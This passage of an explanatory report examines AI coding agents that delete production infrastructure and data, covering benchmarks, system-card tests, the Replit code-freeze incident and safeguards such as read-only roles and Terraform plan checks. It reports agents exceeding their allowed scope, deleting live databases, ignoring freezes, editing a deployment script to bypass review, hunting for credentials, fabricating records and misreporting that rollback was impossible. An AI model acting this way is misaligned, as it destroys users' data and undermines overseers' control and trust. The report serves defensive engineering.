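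A run can count as both wrong target and excessive scope. The published percentages imply that 84% to 95% of wrong-target runs, depending on the agent, also had excessive scope, so adding the two rates would count most wrong-target runs twice.

The agents worked without confirmation prompts. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model, using the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source one):

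| Combination | Runs with action | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

The paper's results table shows that agents crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives this share as 55.8–67.8%, but that range applies only to runs in which the agent acted.

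DeepSeek-v4 crossed the most boundaries but also had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs. It acted far more often than the other models and was no less accurate when it did, so a benchmark that counted only completed jobs would have ranked it first.

### Vague targets matter more than danger

The certainty of the target had the largest effect. The results below pool all five combinations and give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4:

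| Target | Runs with action | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest wording | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent acted. Some drop in safe success was unavoidable, since an agent that has to choose among several matching objects will often choose wrongly. Agents could have asked which object the user meant, but with the vaguest wording they still acted in well over half of the runs. Even when the request named the target, agents crossed a boundary in almost a third of the runs in which they acted.

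Unclear intent did less harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 50.9% with the clearest intent to 29.4% with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out what a loosely worded request means if only one object fits it.

Agents acted almost as often when the blast radius, or possible damage, was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%), and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Acting isn't always wrong when the blast radius is large. An agent should usually go ahead if a user names one production server and clearly asks for its deletion. Caution matters most when the target is unclear and the damage would be large, and these averages don't isolate that combination.

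How often agents asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness gives the model a tool for asking the user questions, though they didn't test this.

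Infrastructure jobs had the worst results. Agents acted too broadly in 77.2% of all infrastructure runs, compared with 14.4% for jobs such as closing old issues. Only 12.6% of the infrastructure runs were safe successes. No run can be in both groups, so agents must have acted in at least 89.8% of the infrastructure runs, well above the benchmark average. According to Ji and colleagues, these jobs go through settings that many services share, so a change meant for one service easily affects others.

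The infrastructure jobs include raising a processor quota, silencing an alert and shortening the time that debug logs are kept. None requires the agent to delete a server or a database. The 77.2% therefore measures how often agents changed more than they should have on such jobs, and should not be quoted as a rate of destroyed databases.

### Why these figures aren't accident rates

The benchmark's rates depend on the mix of prompt wordings, which the researchers chose. Three-quarters of the prompts don't fully specify the target. Based on the pooled figures, agents would have crossed a boundary in about 23% of runs if every prompt had named its target, and in about 54% if every prompt had used the vaguest wording. Nobody has measured how often real users write each kind of prompt.

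The test conditions also differ from real work. The agents ran in sealed containers, where imitations of `kubectl` and other large tools returned realistic output. Nobody had to approve commands, although users of real agents approve nearly all of them. The containers also lacked context that a person at the company would have, such as which workspace a colleague was using that morning. Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test", but the missing approvals and context are reasons to expect lower rates in practice.

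Each job has one correct action, so a sensible alternative can count as a mistake. Four of the five combinations used small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, which companies may not choose for infrastructure work.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its table lists seven infrastructure jobs, but its text says three. Seven is probably right, because the jobs add up to 69 only with that number. The column for runs in which the agent did none of the things being scored can't be right as printed. It should add up to 100% with safe successes and boundary crossings, but the totals are between 115% and 121%.

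Even with these problems, the effect of the target is large enough to take seriously. It matches the DataTalks.Club case, where the agent had to separate duplicates from production resources with the same names. Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of a vague instruction, but that case fits less well because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### Actions nobody asked for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies that second kind of mistake. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the two rubbish files and asked about the rest.

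The study, from May 2026, has 500 scenarios like this. Each contains traps, which are actions outside the user's request that a program can detect afterwards. Before testing agents, the researchers ran a careful script and a reckless one through each scenario, and kept the scenario only if the careful script set off fewer traps. This checked that the scenario could distinguish careful agents from reckless ones. They recorded both shell commands and the changes agents made with built-in file tools, which don't appear in a shell record.

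About 7,500 runs covered four harnesses and six models. A run counted as overeager if the agent set off at least one trap. Three of the models ran in every harness:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed more tasks, averaging 74.8% across the three models compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. A company that compares only models could miss much of the difference in risk.

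For deletions, though, the advantage of OpenHands is less clear. Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported results by category. In the 25 cleanup scenarios, OpenHands set off traps in 20.0% of runs, Claude Code in 8.0% and Gemini CLI in 36.0%. The first two percentages fit 10 of 50 runs and 2 of 25, too few to say whether OpenHands or Claude Code is safer. In the scenarios about destroying data, Claude Code and OpenHands set off no traps, while Gemini CLI set one off in 12.8% of runs.

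The researchers also tested whether telling the agent its limits helps, by giving Claude Code 76 scenarios with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to the abstract, the rate rose with every model tested this way, but it gives the rates before and after only for GLM-4.6. The abstract attributes those rates to Claude Code without mentioning that it was running another company's model.

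In the main set of 500, where other features of the scenarios also varied, stating the limits lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the smaller test, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without a consent passage was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. The study is therefore some evidence that stated limits help, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

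The detection program probably flagged too many runs. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the program's 25 flags. According to Qu and colleagues, all six errors came from one category, in which a faulty rule could set off a trap when there was nothing to check. Removing that category would lower the rates, especially for Claude Code, which the program flagged in 73.3% of the category's runs in the repeat experiment.

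The two benchmarks' percentages can't be compared directly. Overeager Coding Agents requires every scenario to have a safe way to finish, while in many UnderSpecBench prompts the agent can't tell which object the user means. Most of the scenarios involve files and settings on a developer's computer, so the results apply to cloud commands only by analogy.

### Whether newer models do better

Developers also test for destructive actions and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplace applications, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, compared with 0.0% for Astra.

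When the models also received a policy on when to ask for confirmation, as they do by default in OpenAI's deployments, the rate was 0.0% for the earlier models too. The test therefore can't show a difference between generations under those conditions. OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

Another test in the card is closer to infrastructure work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. One language model simulated the tools' responses, and another looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%).

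The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra may have behaved better partly because it treated some tasks as possible tests. It mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, but this check could not exclude tasks that a model treated as possible tests without mentioning it.

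Some of Astra's remaining mistakes resemble the reported incidents. In one task, a rule allowed production deployments only from reviewed code, and Astra changed the deployment script to get around it. Astra also received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. The PocketOS agent could send its deletion request only because it had searched for a token.

Tests of Anthropic's models had similar results. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test based on Claude Code, the tester wrote the start of the model's output. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, did so in 40–48%. Mythos Preview's rate was more than twenty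 times as high in the second test as in the first, so a single percentage from a system card is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was.

Later Anthropic models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* rates Mythos 5 slightly behind the older Mythos Preview in tests of overall behaviour, and says Mythos 5 still sometimes takes destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

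A critic on LessWrong, in *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from scores on everyday tasks. The objection matters less for accidental deletions, because they happen during everyday tasks. The critic also writes that GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse than Anthropic's models at avoiding destructive actions. If so, Astra's improvement is partly due to the comparison with a weak predecessor.

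Clear limits still seem to make a difference for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked internet targets outside them. According to OpenAI's card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The exercises were unusually difficult, and Astra often suspected they were simulated, so these rates don't apply to a request to clean up a staging server.

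According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the cards described here no longer cover the newest generation.

Newer models from both companies do better than older ones on most of these tests. The companies designed and ran nearly all of the tests themselves, and none measures how often a model runs `terraform destroy` on the wrong target. Nobody has published UnderSpecBench results for the newer models. Rerunning it would be a simple way to find out whether they now ask when the target is unclear.

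### What counts of incidents can show

Incident collections, unlike benchmarks, record real damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products and has a commercial interest in a large number. The count covers damage in general, so only some of the cases will be deletions of cloud infrastructure.

Even a perfect list of 188 deletions wouldn't show how frequent they are without the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted something important. No public source gives that number. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million such sessions, and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion.

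The number of cases is uncertain too. Grigorev and Crane published their own incidents, but a company that restores a database overnight has little reason to tell anyone. If only one deletion in a hundred becomes public, 188 reported cases would mean 18,800 real ones. A collection may also overcount by treating a disputed case as settled or listing one event twice. The count might rise because agents are getting worse, because more people are using them, or because journalists became more interested after the first few stories.

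Collections of cases are more useful for showing how deletions happen. The cases in this report show that an agent can delete production resources by using a restored state file or a token meant for another job. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible and to suggest a safeguard against it.

OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks comes closest of these sources to measuring frequency, because it reports both the number of tasks and the number of serious flags. At Astra's rate, a company that gave an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about 19 serious flags in 30 days. But those flags include many things besides deletion, and the tasks came from the employees of one AI company.

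Cloud providers could produce a better figure because they receive every deletion request and sometimes a support call afterwards. But they would first need to identify the agents' requests, which is difficult while many agents use an employee's login.

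## Why instructions, code freezes and approvals did not stop deletions

In at least three reported cases, someone had told the agent to be careful. Grigorev says he told his agent not to touch production, the PocketOS agent was under written rules about destructive commands, and Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze before Replit's agent deleted his database in July 2025. Instructions like these make a deletion less likely, but they don't change what the agent's login allows it to do.

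### Rules in a prompt and enforced permissions

Suppose the owner of the small online shop writes "Never delete the orders database" in the agent's instructions. The harness includes this sentence in the text it sends the model, along with the task, the earlier commands and their output. Nothing checks the model's next command against the instruction, so if the model writes a command to delete the database, the harness runs it.

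The owner could instead give the agent a database login that can read orders but not delete them. The database checks every request against the login's permissions, so it rejects the deletion even if the model has misinterpreted the rule or no longer follows it after hours of work.

The experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests that written rules help, but even a small failure rate adds up over many commands. An agent that follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 opportunities.

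Permissions can also fail if someone makes them too broad, as Amazon says happened with Kiro, or leaves a stronger credential where the agent can find it. The owner can look for these mistakes in advance by logging in as the agent and trying to delete a test record. Testing a written rule is less informative, because a model that obeys it in the test may not obey it in a longer conversation. Written rules are still useful for requests that are hard to express as permissions, such as "ask me before you remove anything a customer might miss".

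### Lemkin's trial of Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that on 11 July 2025 Lemkin began posting about his attempt to build a working app in 30 days with Replit's agent. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and having the agent write the code. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

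The agent deleted the data by running a database command, `npm run db:push`, on a hosted platform, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It did not use Terraform. `npm run` starts one of the project's scripts by name, and developers often use the name `db:push` for a script that changes a database's structure to match the code. Such a script can drop a table that is no longer defined in the code, but the press accounts don't explain exactly how this one removed the data.

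Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. A company can enforce a code freeze by having its repository or deployment system reject changes, but Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions to the agent. A separate instruction in a file called `replit.md` prohibited changes without explicit permission. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Even an enforced code freeze might not have helped, because locking the code files doesn't stop a command from changing the database.

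At the time, Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. An agent testing a change was therefore connected to the live records, and no permissions blocked its access to them.

The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post dated 18 July in which Lemkin says the deletion happened at the end of the previous day. Lemkin called the database "production", which The Stack considers a grand term for a quickly built pet project. According to heise online, Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo.

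### What Lemkin, the agent and Replit each said

Lemkin published screenshots but not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack points out. The main claims come from three sources:

| Point | Lemkin | The agent | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent deleted the production database during a freeze | Admitted it | Confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
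| Reason | Repeats the agent's explanation | It "panicked" when the database appeared empty | None given in its chief executive's reply |
| Recovery | Rollback worked | Rollback was impossible | Backups existed, with a one-click restore |
| Freeze | Impossible to enforce | Admitted violating it | Promised a mode for planning without changes |

Replit confirmed the deletion, which matters because a screenshot of an agent admitting something doesn't prove that it happened. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Amjad Masad wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

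The explanation that the agent panicked has much less support, though SaaStr repeats it almost as fact. It comes from answers the agent gave after the deletion, like the PocketOS agent's confession. If the database did appear empty before the deletion, either a query had failed or something had already removed the data, and the published accounts don't show which.

Other parts of the agent's confession are doubtful. It claimed to have destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been posting about the project for about a week and put his lost time at around 100 hours. At Lemkin's request, it also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, but this score was not based on any measurement.

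### Whether the fabricated records came first

Lemkin was complaining about fabricated data before the deletion. According to Gil's timeline, the agent was inventing people and overwriting real entries with fake ones by day four, and it deleted the database on day eight. Tom's Hardware also reports that Lemkin had learned to expect made-up data, among other problems, before he discovered the deletion.

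The agent began fabricating data before it deleted the database, so the fabrication can't have started as a way to cover up the deletion. Some headlines suggest the opposite order. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) can be read as saying that the agent deleted the real people and then invented replacements to hide it. The claim about 4,000 fictional people comes from a LinkedIn video that Lemkin made after the deletion, and the reports don't include the date when those records were created.

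It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them to code changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes them from the video, just after mentioning the fictional people. Neither account shows that Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to delete the database.

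### The false claim about rollback

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. Lemkin believed this at first, but on 19 July he reported that rollback had worked.

The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start documentation already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, and suggests that Lemkin should have read it. SaaStr blames the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Both can be right, since the agent answered confidently without the relevant information and Lemkin initially didn't check the answer.

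This mistake could have been worse than the deletion. A user who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding the database or close the project while a usable backup still exists. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. Users can check for backups without relying on the agent by looking at the platform's own list or asking its support staff.

On 20 July, after the recovery, Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had violated his again within seconds of his post.

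### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, reports that Replit also announced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss work with the agent without changing the code. Plan Mode helps a user who wants advice during a freeze, but SaaStr notes that it still doesn't seem to enforce one.

Separating the databases is the more important change. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but can't modify the production one. For most apps, it can inspect production data through a read-only copy. Permissions now partly enforce Lemkin's instruction to leave production alone, even if a user forgets to give it.

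Changes to the development database's structure still reach production when the user publishes the app. If an agent removes a column during development, publishing can delete the live data in that column. Replit flags such changes and asks the user to approve them first, so preventing this loss depends on the user reading the warning.

A rollback now leaves the database as it is by default, and restoring production is a separate procedure, according to Replit's documentation. An agent that learned from the 2025 incident that a rollback restores the database could now make the opposite mistake from the agent in that incident, by telling a user that a rollback will bring the data back.

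### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue as people gradually paying less attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Anthropic also tested how often people approve a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

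The testers had less to lose than an engineer working on a live system, and some may have assumed that nothing in the test environment mattered. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Still, even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved a command they should have rejected.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it was promoting auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier decides whether to block a command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but in Anthropic's earlier post it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A classifier is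 outside the agent's control, but it can misjudge a command, so it doesn't guarantee a refusal the way a read-only login does.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python program can send a deletion request to a cloud provider. If the agent also uses Terraform's `-auto-approve`, it can delete an environment without asking.

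### What a command doesn't show

A user who reads commands carefully can also approve the wrong one. They can't tell from the text of `npm run db:push` whether it will delete data. They would have to open the project's script and compare the database structure defined in the code with the current one. `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file, so if someone replaces that file, the same command can delete different resources.

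An agent's explanation can make a bad command look reasonable, as it did for Grigorev. Anthropic lists misjudged blast radius as one reason agents take dangerous actions, for example when an agent assumes a shared resource is only for testing. If the person approving the command learned about the resource from the agent's summary, they will probably make the same assumption.

### Production tables dropped without harm

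*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for their AI agents' individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its contents, on production systems.

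Both were scratch tables that the developers had recently created and intended to rebuild. A review found that the actions were authorised, and no production data was lost. The company therefore didn't treat them as security incidents, which was reasonable for the two events. But the agents could have deleted a table of customer records with the same settings and login, because the controls didn't distinguish it from a scratch table.

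A team can work this way for a long time without trouble. If one in 200 such commands would damage an important table, the team would have about a 78% chance of running 50 without harm. The developers would have saved time on every command and would have little reason to suspect that the settings were risky.

Salomon and colleagues work at a security company and use the case to argue for a new way of recording such weaknesses. They anonymised the case and withheld the underlying records, and they make no claim about how common it is. The case supports the narrower point that a harmless result doesn't show that the settings are safe.

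### When approvals are worth the delay

Approvals could work better if they were rare and showed what a command would affect. For the online shop, a useful prompt would name the production orders database, show how many orders it holds and warn that deleting it also deletes the automated backups. The owner could then recognise the mistake without knowing the AWS command.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the work plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These plans describe proposed work and are not Terraform plans, and users may reject them because they want a different design. The gap therefore shows only that users don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands didn't test a prompt that listed the affected resources, so it doesn't show how many more mistakes such a prompt would catch.

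The main objection to requiring approval is that waiting for it defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if every file change and command needs permission. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though busier teams may be quicker to adopt it. Frequent permission requests can also reduce safety. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely.

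This objection applies strongly to asking before every command, but much less to asking before an irreversible deletion in production. If an agent runs 200 commands in a day and two of them could delete live data, asking about those two takes little time. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the poor results of manual review in its experiment. That advice makes sense if the reviewer has only a few changes to read and enough information to judge them.

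The two commands are hard to find among the 200. A filter for words such as "delete" and "destroy" would miss `npm run db:push`. Replit's publishing step instead checks the planned database changes, flags those that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production. It also prompts the user to confirm renamed tables and columns, because Replit drops the old data without that confirmation.

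## Safeguards that limit deletion and make recovery possible

Technical safeguards don't depend on anyone reading the agent's commands carefully. But each has gaps, so protecting the small online shop's orders database takes several of them.

### Separate accounts for production and testing

A login for one cloud account has no access to another unless somebody grants it. If the shop keeps production and testing in separate AWS accounts, an agent signed in only to the test account can't delete the production database, even if it runs `terraform destroy` with the production state file.

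The main drawback of separate accounts is that each needs its own network, logins and monitoring, though a small project may have little to duplicate. After the deletion, Grigorev was considering separate development and production accounts for his new site.

Separate accounts don't protect production if the agent can find credentials for it. People who work in both accounts often keep both sets of credentials on the same computer, where one command option switches between them. Separate accounts also don't help when the agent has to work in production, for example to repair a live service.

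### A role that can plan but not delete

For production jobs, the owner can split the work between two roles. The agent's role can only read the production resources and the state file, which is enough to investigate a fault and make a Terraform plan. A delivery pipeline uses the second role to apply the plan after someone has approved it. If the agent runs `terraform destroy` or tries to delete resources with a direct AWS command, AWS blocks it because the agent's role doesn't permit deletion.

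The safest permission policy lists the few actions the agent may take, mostly ones whose names start with `Describe` or `List`. A policy that allows everything except specific delete actions is quicker to write but easier to get wrong, because an agent can destroy data without a delete command. For example, an agent that can change a storage bucket's settings can add a rule that removes every file after one day.

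Somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent can't continue when it needs a permission nobody anticipated. The role also needs some write access if the team locks its state file, because `terraform plan` normally writes a lock to the shared storage.

A less obvious gap is that Terraform's state file can contain the database's username and password in plain text, according to OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of older documentation for Terraform's AWS provider. An agent that reads the file to make a plan can use them to connect to the database and drop its tables without sending AWS a deletion request. The owner can prevent this by keeping the database on a network that the agent's computer can't reach, or by having AWS generate the password and store it outside the state file.

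Restricting the role also has no effect on credentials the agent finds in other files, such as the PocketOS token. Ji and colleagues propose, but didn't test, having the operating system on the agent's computer intercept the low-level calls behind destructive operations and either block them or require outside confirmation. This would probably protect local files better than cloud databases, because a cloud deletion leaves the computer as an encrypted web request that looks much like a harmless one.

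### Shared state with locking and versions

Terraform doesn't start with an empty state file on a new laptop if the file is kept in shared storage, such as S3, AWS's file storage service. Grigorev calls using shared storage the most important of his changes.

When Terraform stores its state file in S3, the operator has to turn on locking, which prevents two runs from changing the file at the same time. S3 versioning keeps earlier copies of the file, so an operator can undo an accidental overwrite. Both cost little. An agent that clears a lock without checking whether the run that created it has ended may let two runs overlap.

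Restoring an earlier version of the state file brings back Terraform's record of the resources but not the resources themselves. If Terraform has deleted the orders database, the restored file will list a database that no longer exists.

`terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file, so an accurate file also makes the deletion more thorough. Teams can limit this by keeping a separate state file for each environment and another for the resources that hold data. If the shop's web server and database are in different Terraform projects, destroying the web server's project doesn't delete the database.

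### A saved plan that Terraform applies unchanged

An ordinary `terraform apply` makes a new plan, which may differ from the one a colleague reviewed an hour earlier. To avoid this, the operator saves the plan, has someone read it, and applies that file:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has a different lineage or has changed since the operator made the plan. If Grigorev's agent had saved a destroy plan while the state file listed only the duplicates, Terraform should have refused to apply that plan after the agent unpacked the archive.

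The review delays each change. On a busy project, each apply also makes everyone else's saved plans out of date, so they have to make new ones and have them reviewed again.

Before applying a saved plan, Terraform checks whether the state file has changed, but it doesn't check how people are using the resources. If a colleague starts storing customer files on a test disk after the review, the saved plan to delete that disk is still valid. Applying a saved plan also skips the usual confirmation prompt, so a reviewer who missed a deletion doesn't get another chance to catch it.

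### An automatic check of the plan

A program can read every plan and involve a person only when a plan would delete something that holds data. Terraform can export a saved plan as JSON, a structured text format that programs read easily. In the export, each resource has a list of actions, and a replacement appears as both `delete` and `create`. The check has five steps:

1. Save the plan to a file.
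2. Export the file as JSON.
3. Read the type and the list of actions for each resource.
4. If the type is stateful and the actions include `delete`, put the resource on a review list.
5. If the review list is empty, apply the saved plan. Otherwise stop and show the list to a person.

The export takes one command, `terraform show -json tfplan > plan.json`. A short Python program can do the rest, apart from the apply itself:

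```
import json, sys

STATEFUL = {"aws_db_instance", "aws_ebs_volume",
            "aws_dynamodb_table", "aws_s3_bucket"}

plan = json.load(open("plan.json"))
review = [r["address"] for r in plan.get("resource_changes", [])
          if r["type"] in STATEFUL
          and "delete" in r["change"]["actions"]]

if review:
    print("Human review needed:", *review)
    sys.exit(1)
```

Suppose an agent prepares this plan for the shop:

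| Resource | Actions | Stateful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws_instance.web` | `update` | No | Continue |
| `aws_security_group.web` | `create` | No | Continue |
| `aws_instance.test` | `delete` | No | Continue |
| `aws_ebs_volume.photos` | `update` | Yes | Continue |
| `aws_db_instance.orders` | `delete`, `create` | Yes | Stop for review |

Terraform's summary line would read "Plan: 2 to add, 2 to change, 2 to destroy", which doesn't distinguish the old test server from the orders database. The program prints `aws_db_instance.orders` and exits with an error, so the pipeline doesn't apply anything. A program that looked only for resources with `delete` as their only action would miss the database, because it is being replaced and so has two actions, `delete` and `create`.

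The check protects only the types it lists as stateful. It would let Terraform delete a web server that has customers' photos on its own disk, because `aws_instance` isn't on the list. A stricter team could instead list the types that are safe to delete and require a review before deleting anything else. This would produce more false alarms, but it would also catch types that nobody had thought about.

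The plan shows some harmful changes as an `update` rather than a deletion. One is setting a database's backup retention to zero days, which turns off its automated backups and removes the existing ones. Another is turning off deletion protection. The program should therefore also stop when a plan changes either setting.

Even with these additions, the check would allow many changes that delete nothing but affect a whole service. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in changes to deployment, traffic and capacity. In their benchmark, agents acted too broadly in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic jobs.

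An agent that can run `terraform apply` by itself can skip the check, so the check is reliable only if the pipeline that runs it is the only thing with permission to apply plans. The agent also should not be able to edit the program or its list.

### Terraform's `prevent_destroy` and AWS's deletion protection

The shop's owner can also protect the database itself, once in Terraform and once at AWS:

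```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine              = "postgres"
  deletion_protection = true     # AWS refuses to delete it

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true       # Terraform refuses to plan it
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy` set, Terraform returns an error for any plan that would delete the database, including one that would delete it in order to replace it. This would have stopped the encryption mistake in the drift examples. It would also have stopped the removal of one of three numbered tables, because that plan replaced two tables that were still in the configuration.

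HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* advises using the setting "sparingly" because it makes some legitimate changes impossible to apply and stops `terraform destroy` from working for the whole project. The value must also be written as `true` or `false`. A team can't use a variable to switch it on only in production, so a temporary test copy built from the same files has the same protection.

The protection disappears if someone removes the resource from the configuration. According to HashiCorp, Terraform doesn't record the setting in the state file. If an agent deletes the whole `orders` block, it deletes the `prevent_destroy` line too, and the next apply deletes the database. Renaming the block without recording the move has the same effect, because the configuration no longer has any settings for the old address. An operator who wants Terraform to stop managing a database without deleting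 it can use a `removed` block with `destroy = false`.

AWS's deletion protection doesn't have this gap, because AWS stores the setting with the database and applies it to requests from Terraform, the command line and the AWS web console. But it takes effect later than `prevent_destroy`, when the request reaches AWS. By then Terraform may already have deleted the web server and other unprotected resources, so the site can go down even though the orders in the database survive.

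Whether a database has this protection by default depends on the tool used to create it. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that databases created on the AWS website have it turned on. According to OpenFabr, Terraform's AWS provider leaves it off by default. A company that switches from the website to infrastructure as code could therefore lose the protection on new databases without anyone deciding to remove it.

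An agent with permission to modify the database can also turn off the protection with one command, which AWS says causes no outage. An agent trying to finish a cleanup may see the refusal as another error to fix. Grigorev turned on both protections and expects them to make deletion harder, while acknowledging that someone can still remove them from the command line. They make deletion much harder if the agent's role can't modify the database.

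Neither setting protects the data inside the database. A command such as `DROP TABLE` leaves the database server running, so it doesn't count as a deletion in AWS or Terraform.

### Which database backups survive

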